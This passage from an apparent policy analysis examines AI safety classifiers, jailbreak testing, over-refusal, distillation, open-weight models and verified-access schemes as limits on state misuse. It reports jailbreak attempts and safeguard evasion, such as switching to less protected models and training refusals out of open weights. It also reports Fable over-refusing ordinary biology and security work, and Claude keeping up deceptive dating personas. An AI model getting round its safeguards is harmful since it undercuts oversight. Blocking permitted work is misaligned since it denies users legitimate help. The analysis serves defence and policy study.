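Here a is the list of internal numbers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Averaging over neighbouring tokens stops one odd word from triggering a block. The model already computes a, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe that used every layer of the model let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeed.

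In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of their scores. The table compares this system with earlier versions. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
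|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheap first stage | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in added computation. If the older system added 23.7%, the newest would add less than 1%. The fall in refusals is smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073%.

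The newest system's weakness rate is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average and, if the attempts were independent, would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest system is probably more robust, but this test alone can't establish by how much.

All of these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For hacking, much of the evidence comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with a broader set of classifiers. In an internal test, the classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on offensive tasks, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that the test included no attempts to evade them. An outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Single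 requests are a fairly easy test, though. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but did less well once the developer split up the work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, so the filter partly serves to give account enforcement more time to act.

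### Stricter filters on stronger models

A company can decide whether to block a doubtful request by comparing the expected harm of answering it with the expected harm of refusing it. Let p be the probability that the user will misuse the answer, H the harm that would follow, and C the harm of blocking an honest user. Blocking is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as p being greater than C/(C + H). If H is 1,000 times C, the company should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse. If a stronger model raises H to 10,000 times C, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the filter has to stop many more honest users.

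H is the extra harm beyond what the user could do with other tools. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it grades jailbreaks. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic's tests showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Their filters mainly kept novices from recreating known weapons. Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable, are much more capable. They did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill useful in gene therapy but one that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its models would seriously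 help someone with dangerous biology, so it launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra caution a "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model instead of leaving them unanswered, which reduces C and makes a wide margin easier to justify.

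Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

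### The cost to honest users

At launch, Fable's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't an error rate, but it is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology or security. The filters interfered far more with users who do. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". The security researcher Matt Suiche found that even asking for secure code triggered the filters.

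In a small test, the anonymous author seconds0 found a similar pattern for biology. Fable blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked none of the 120. The questions came mostly from subjects close to the forbidden ones, so the 36% rate doesn't measure how often Fable blocks questions in ordinary use.

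A company can reduce over-refusal quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify permitted harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology interventions fell by about 85%, although the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests the looser filters miss. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, though it had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

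Benchmarks show some of the lost performance. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the filtered model scored 55.8% on a coding test, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. But most people could not use Mythos. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that without a filtered Fable, people would have had a weaker Opus model in every session, instead of only in the 5% in which the filters intervened. This is a good argument as long as Anthropic would otherwise have held back the stronger model.

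### Zhipu and the avian influenza researcher

Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest that strict filters can affect determined users. The first is about a company copying a model and the second is about biology, so both apply to state hacking and propaganda only by analogy.

Over ten days in June 2026, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to record the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. It used that reasoning to train its own GLM models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges in that period to the company. Banning individual accounts is a weak defence against an organisation that can obtain so many.

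Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu specifically sought hacking skills. Its researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into practice challenges for American models to solve. They tried Fable first, but its cyber safeguards degraded the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The other company's model supplied the solutions, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded them.

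The employees' stated reason is unusually direct evidence that a filter worked. However, Zhipu still got its solutions from another company's best model. The filter protected Fable's abilities, but it could have kept Zhipu from acquiring such skills only if every comparable model had been equally well protected.

In the second case, a researcher was planning experiments on highly pathogenic avian influenza, including how the virus adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution in a region where Anthropic offers no service, and used rented American servers and a privacy-focused email provider to reach Claude. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data analysis and the scientific literature. The plan included mutations associated with airborne spread. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural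 strain early, but could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

All of the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, on Claude Haiku 4.5. Both belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the exchanges were limited to these models because its biology classifiers robustly block this kind of work on the stronger ones. It estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given.

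Anthropic doesn't describe any blocked attempts by this researcher to use a stronger model, so price or habit may also have influenced the choice of model. The work continued for weeks despite the filters, until Anthropic discovered the account. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the filters limited the uplift, and account enforcement then stopped the access.

Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos in the period its report covers, which ended in August 2026. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because Fable had been generally available for only about two months and the report wouldn't include any attackers who got past both the filters and the investigators.

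### Exploit developers and defenders

Filters are hardest to justify where attackers and defenders do the same work. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, whose activity it considers espionage, although it names no agency behind them. They had Claude take apart the software in security products, suggest weaknesses, write code to exploit them and test the code on copies in a lab. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. A security company testing its own product might use Claude in the same way.

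Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable into four categories by how much they help attackers and defenders. It prohibits work such as building ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It classes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit development as high-risk dual use, and blocks these for ordinary users as well. Lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, often gets through, and the filters aren't supposed to block routine defence such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic tries to block the discovery of vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't find them.

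This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it can't distinguish the Changsha group from a tester whose client has given permission. The permission is in a contract outside the conversation, and anyone can claim to have one. A filter strict enough to stop the group therefore stops the tester too, unless the company makes exceptions for people it has checked, as Anthropic does for some security professionals. Testers write exploits to prove a weakness is real and to confirm a repair works. If the attackers can switch to another model while the tester keeps to approved tools, the filter may leave the client less safe.

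The same problem arises in biology. A state-supported researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom molecules and optimise new ones, which could have become painkillers or paralysing agents. Anthropic's classifier mostly allowed this work by design, because it targets known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Anthropic concluded that in such technical areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

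### Propaganda as forbidden content

Malware is easier to define than propaganda. A program that secretly sends a victim's passwords to a stranger does so no matter who wrote it, and a filter can often detect this in the code. A tweet praising Kenya's energy minister is ordinary politics if one Kenyan posts it, but it is part of an influence operation if a paid operator posts fifty versions under invented names.

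Mu and colleagues' method needs statements that a grader can check by reading the request and the answer. A grader can easily check whether a text supports a political position, but a filter based on that would block speechwriters, campaigners and students. The actual problem is that the writer is hiding a government employer, and the text usually contains no sign of this.

A commercial fraud described in the same Anthropic report suggests how such a filter might perform. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange showed that customers believed they were talking to humans. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. Someone running a network of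 fake citizens could use similar instructions, with politics in place of romance.

The published evidence also covers propaganda less thoroughly. Fable's new blocking classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Yuan and colleagues report results for wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, with no separate figures for influence operations. Good results in those areas don't show how well a model would recognise a covert political campaign.

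Models can still refuse when the request reveals the deception, as ChatGPT did with the plan to discredit Takaichi. For less obvious requests, even a working filter might achieve little. When a filter passes a request to a weaker model, a hacker can lose a great deal, but a propagandist who needs fifty short tweets probably loses very little, because weaker models also write good tweets.

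## The case that open-weight models let states avoid both

Filters and bans work because a company stands between the operator and the model. With an open-weight model no company does, and a developer that comes to regret publishing the weights (the trained parameters) can't recall the copies. The argument that this defeats both defences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state can run a capable model itself.
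2. No company can then see what the state does with the model, or ban it.
3. The state can cheaply train away whatever refusals the model came with.
4. Bans and refusals therefore only inconvenience a determined state.

Different sources support different parts of this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the release of weights irreversible and notes that developers can't make users adopt later fixes. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users but would do little to stop a government. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open distribution makes many standard protections ineffective, and proposes controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models.

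The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a related dispute over whether developers should openly release models with dangerous capabilities. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, opposes such releases, while Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sees openness as a form of defence. A person on either side could accept that states will use these models.

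The conclusion is easier to dispute than the premises, because a state that can switch models may still lose something by switching. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes a version of this point, arguing that even if an open-weight model arrives six months after an equally good closed one, we can't infer from that gap how long a particular actor needs to change models or mount an attack.

### Local models in Chinese state work

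Much of the public evidence on self-hosting comes from the user whom ChatGPT refused to help with a plan against Japan's prime minister. The user's status reports described "cyber special operations", a programme of covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. According to one report, 300 operators worked in a single province, and other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The user listed more than 100 tactics and said the teams worked on over 300 foreign platforms.

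OpenAI said the reports described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mainly with open-weight models on local machines. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. "Experimented" could mean anything from a short trial to daily use, and officials who report to superiors have reasons to exaggerate. The claim is still easy to believe, because OpenAI had previously exposed other users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails.

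A military case shows more clearly what a state user does with a local model. Anthropic banned a researcher in China's defence industry, whom it linked to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through the project, they changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

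The researcher also ran a separate local model on an internal network that Anthropic couldn't reach, and connected it to the software Claude had engineered. As with the Malian consultant's surveillance platform, a ban couldn't disable what the user had already built. But both users had a local model and still used Claude for the engineering, which suggests that their local models weren't good enough for it.

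Some Chinese operators use American models even for work that seems easy. OpenAI pointed out in June 2026 that the two operations it had just banned used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy when they could have used Chinese models, and said it couldn't determine why. One possible reason is that both operations wanted pictures as well as text, including comic strips and political cartoons, which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 can't draw. Another is that the staff of a private contractor may have used the tool they knew.

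State scientists also use restricted models when they could download open-weight ones. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity from institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Researchers at these institutions routinely evaded Anthropic's access controls, and few would go to that trouble if a model they could download worked equally well.

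Nobody can estimate from these cases what share of state operators use open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic only observe the operators who use their services. A unit that moved entirely to local models in 2024 would not appear in their reports.

### Chinese services that passed requests to Claude

The premise that no company can see the state's activity is true only if the state runs the model itself. Many people use DeepSeek or Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an online service. Anthropic discovered that both companies had been silently forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name.

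One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, loaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, and from an IT operator who worked with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry. The operator's requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

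These users probably thought they had avoided American companies. Anthropic could read their requests but couldn't ban them individually, because their accounts were with Moonshot and DeepSeek. It could only cut off the accounts that forwarded the traffic. A security service that learns of this has a strong reason to move its work onto its own machines.

### How far behind open-weight models are

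Testers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. If the gap is six months, an open-weight model released in June performs about as well as the best closed model of the previous December.

The estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares individual models with earlier American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure for the same skills. CAISI's gaps for GLM-5.2 in the table are based on the release dates of the models that GLM-5.2 matched.

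| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

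CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 is twice Epoch AI's average, perhaps because CAISI included problems that developers could not have trained on. It's also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures for hacking show a clear narrowing, since it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May.

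An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in July 2026 of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

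Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models finished it in six or seven.

An attacker can partly make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

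1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the same simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and a failed attempt on a real network may raise an alarm. Repetition also doesn't help if the model can't do the task at all, which seems to have been the case for Kimi K3 with the V8 exploits.

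Such weaknesses may not last long. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its test of long hacking scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Zhipu compared on the V8 test, only those two scored higher.

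### Why the gap matters less for propaganda

A propagandist can do most of their work with an older model. Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Qwen2.5 was among the strongest models by the time OpenAI reported on the Chinese police programme, but either can write an insulting comment about a dissident. The hardware is also easy to get. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

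The police programme's results also suggest that better writing would have made little difference. One status report listed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments. Few of the posts that OpenAI found had reached real people.

Harassment needs even less from the model. The user described filing thousands of complaints about one critic's replies on X and creating dozens of fake accounts in the critic's name, much of which software could have done before chatbots existed. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted the critic's account and that impostor accounts appeared above it in search results, but couldn't confirm what had caused the restriction.

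Live conversation in a less common language is a likely exception. The China-based user who tried to recruit informants in Syria had Claude write messages in Syrian Arabic, translate the replies as they arrived and check whether the deception was convincing. A weaker model might have made a mistake that exposed the user, so losing access to the best models could matter a great deal for this kind of work.

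### What a delay is worth against hackers

The months of delay matter for hacking because defenders can use them. If the best closed models find a flaw and the software's maker repairs it before an open-weight model can find it, attackers with the open-weight model gain nothing from that flaw. AISI describes the gap as a short window in which defenders can prepare.

The benefit depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose an open-weight model arrives six months after an equally good closed one, and a state hacking unit needs another two months to put it to use. The unit will be too late for most targets if most organisations install the repairs within four months, but it will have four months to attack if they take a year. For this reason, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* keeps these periods separate and treats the gap between release dates as weak evidence, by itself, about either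 attack or defence.

For some attacks the delay may already be too short to help. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker who can work from that code doesn't need a model that can find the flaw unaided. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, a trivial sum for a state.

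The comparisons in months also overstate what an ordinary account at an American company offers a hacker. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests of Kimi K3, but the public versions have them on. A state hacker therefore often has to choose between a stronger model that blocks the work and a weaker one that doesn't, and the weaker one may be more useful if the stronger model's safeguards hold.

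When a state runs its own models, filters and bans can at most deny it the extra capability that the best closed model has over the best open-weight one. For hacking, that lead was six or seven months of progress in October 2026.

### Copying a closed model

Distillation lets a developer of open-weight models close part of this gap without making all the discoveries itself. In its simplest form, training on a closed model's answers reduces the quantity

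L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of examples, xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the closed model's answer and q is the probability that the new model gives to that answer. The more likely the new model is to give the same answers, the smaller L becomes. If the answers include the closed model's reasoning, the new model also learns to imitate the steps, which is why the Chinese companies that Anthropic caught were so interested in reasoning.

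The formula also explains why safeguards don't carry over. The new model learns only from the examples its developer keeps, so if the developer throws away the refusals, nothing in the training teaches the model to refuse. Copying the answers also doesn't copy the closed company's classifiers, which stay on its servers, or its stored conversations and the staff who investigate them.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, which used large networks of fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba used these exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot in the same period, and more than 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

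Anthropic's experiments suggest that a developer needs fewer examples than these companies collected, and that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the examples contain little about either. Reasoning is useful for nearly every task, so a model that learns to reason better about ordinary code may also become better at attacking it. Distillation is therefore hard to prevent with filters, because a filter that blocks only hacking questions lets ordinary coding answers through.

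It is less clear how much of the progress in open-weight models comes from copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than it is overall. That would make sense if the closed models rarely showed their best exploit work in the answers Moonshot collected. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains GLM-5.3's strength more simply: Zhipu is very good at building models and has worked on the GLM series since 2021. Zhipu both let GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments and collected solutions from an American model.

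If copying matters even moderately, filters and bans indirectly affect states that never open an account, because making a closed model harder to copy may slow improvement in the open-weight models those states later download. The argument for self-hosting leaves out this effect because it rests on the assumption that the quality of open-weight models doesn't depend on what closed companies do. The effect is probably small as long as developers can switch to a less protected American model, as Zhipu did.

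### Protection inside the weights

Refusals offer little protection once a state has the weights. AISI says someone with access to them can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse. Often there is little to reverse. DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, who easily got past the refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

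Before releasing a model, a developer can instead estimate how dangerous it would be if someone deliberately trained it for harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language model since 2019. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they separately trained it to solve security puzzles in a programming environment.

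Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged below its "high" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss only slightly raised the level of biological ability available to everyone. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This is a careful way to decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't make the released model any safer. The conclusion also depends on which other models are available at the time. As other open-weight models improve, a new release adds less danger by comparison, so one developer after another could pass the test while the capabilities every state can use keep growing.

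Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the training data. They flagged documents using a list of key terms, then checked the flagged documents with a classifier. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material.

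The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas protections added after the main training usually fail within a few dozen steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it came with the question, for instance from a search tool.

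That weakness matters more for a state than for an amateur. A government laboratory has its own documents and experts, and could continue training well beyond 300 million tokens. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, so the result may not hold at that size.

Filtering training data also works better for biology than for hacking or propaganda. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and knowledge of how networks behave, so a model trained without that material would be bad at programming. There is almost nothing to remove for propaganda, because the skill consists of writing persuasively in many languages.

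Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary safeguard with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to find and fix some serious flaws, but it adds little to a gap of several months, and after the release Zhipu had no more control over the model than anyone else.

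### What switching costs a state

Running a model privately takes a computer with enough memory to hold it. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which occupy about 160 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, and the conversation itself needs more memory. That is too much for a normal laptop, but a police department could easily buy a computer that can handle it. The software developer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings could run the model day and night. A state may even save money, since on tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost at $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6.

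Staff are harder to replace. The Iranian provincial unit that Anthropic banned had used Claude as its engineering department, which suggests it was short of engineers. Without Claude, it would have to install and maintain a weaker model and correct more mistakes. The Russian espionage operator had written detailed instructions for the AI agents that ran its attacks, and would have to adapt those instructions to a new model and test them. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI reduce this work because they already contain much of the structure the agents need.

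An operator has to do most of the set-up only once, but it falls behind again each time a company releases a stronger closed model. The lag hardly matters to a unit that writes comments about dissidents, but a unit that attacks well-defended networks could repeatedly find flaws after the defenders have fixed them, provided that the defenders are quick.

The set-up cost per user also depends on how many people share it. In the Chinese police programme, one local installation could serve all 300 operators in a province, and the same engineers could maintain it for years. A small contractor with a single client would have to pay for the hardware and find engineers on its own, which may be one reason contractors are repeatedly found using ChatGPT and Claude.

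## The case for checking who the user is before granting strong capabilities

Anthropic uses a form of verified access for Claude Mythos 5.1, offering it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, but it has looser safeguards for security and life-science work.

Verified access combines account enforcement with model refusals. Before a user sends any requests, the company collects the kind of information that account enforcement uses, such as an employer's name or a record of past work, and uses it to decide how strict the filters should be. This helps honest specialists, such as security testers, whose work looks like an attacker's, but a state has the resources to pose as one of them.

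### Toxins and intent

Anthropic draws mainly on biology to argue for verified access. The researcher who compiled the atlas of venom molecules had a stated medical goal. But the atlas's paralysing compounds derived from toxins that the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, lists as possible incapacitating agents. The researcher knew about the problem and cited articles on the dual use of protein design.

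Another researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization treats as a priority threat. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of both vague. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project or just protecting unpublished work, and a classifier can't distinguish the two from the reports.

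Claude Opus 5 also drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the plan was to weaken the virus in mice by deleting a gene. But knowing which genes disable the immune response would be just as useful to someone who wanted to strengthen a virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its sign-up details did not help identify the scientist.

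Anthropic concluded from cases like these that "the only safe way" to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes. It would still filter the most dangerous material, but for the rest it would rely on evidence about accounts and institutions, plus some stored data. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes a similar view from Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense. He wants only trusted researchers to have such models, because Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

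However, Anthropic's historical example suggests that checking individual scientists isn't enough. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. These researchers could have passed an identity check and described their purpose honestly. Anthropic would have to judge the institution instead, but that is an imprecise test, because only some of the roughly 35 research efforts it traced to adversarial states' institutions had notable dual-use potential.

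Anthropic didn't have to settle what either toxin researcher intended. It banned both in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region.

### What the schemes check and unlock

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 selected organisations early access to Mythos models for defensive security, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It later announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries. OpenAI opened a programme for security professionals, now called Daybreak, in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

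By late 2026 both companies had tiers that anyone eligible could apply for. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's description of Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Individual approval covers one person |
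| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying alone | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
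| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | The GPT-6 Cyber model needs separate approval |

Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and keeps its biology filters on in the cyber tiers. OpenAI doesn't reduce refusals until the user or administrator turns that setting on.

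An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence of real security work as well. An established testing firm can qualify with, for example, a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs:

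- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

OpenAI says its individual members need a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that they must also pass a government ID check and the kind of customer check banks use.

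The biology schemes are newer and more selective. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Members also name someone to watch for insider threats, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.1.

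Anthropic sometimes checks identity outside these programmes too. *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may be asked to verify their identity when they access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety measures. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs. This is an easy way to test a suspicious account, and an operator with hundreds of accounts would need hundreds of documents and faces.

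### Country and ownership

The rules on country and ownership are the crudest form of verification. They are quick to apply because they require no judgement about purpose, but country and ownership are only loosely related to state misuse. The consultant in Mali, the French advertising agency and the surveillance vendor S2T were not Chinese, Russian or Iranian. Anthropic's ownership rule also covers only formal ownership, so an intelligence service can get around it by controlling a firm through a local owner who holds all the shares, or by hiring an outside firm.

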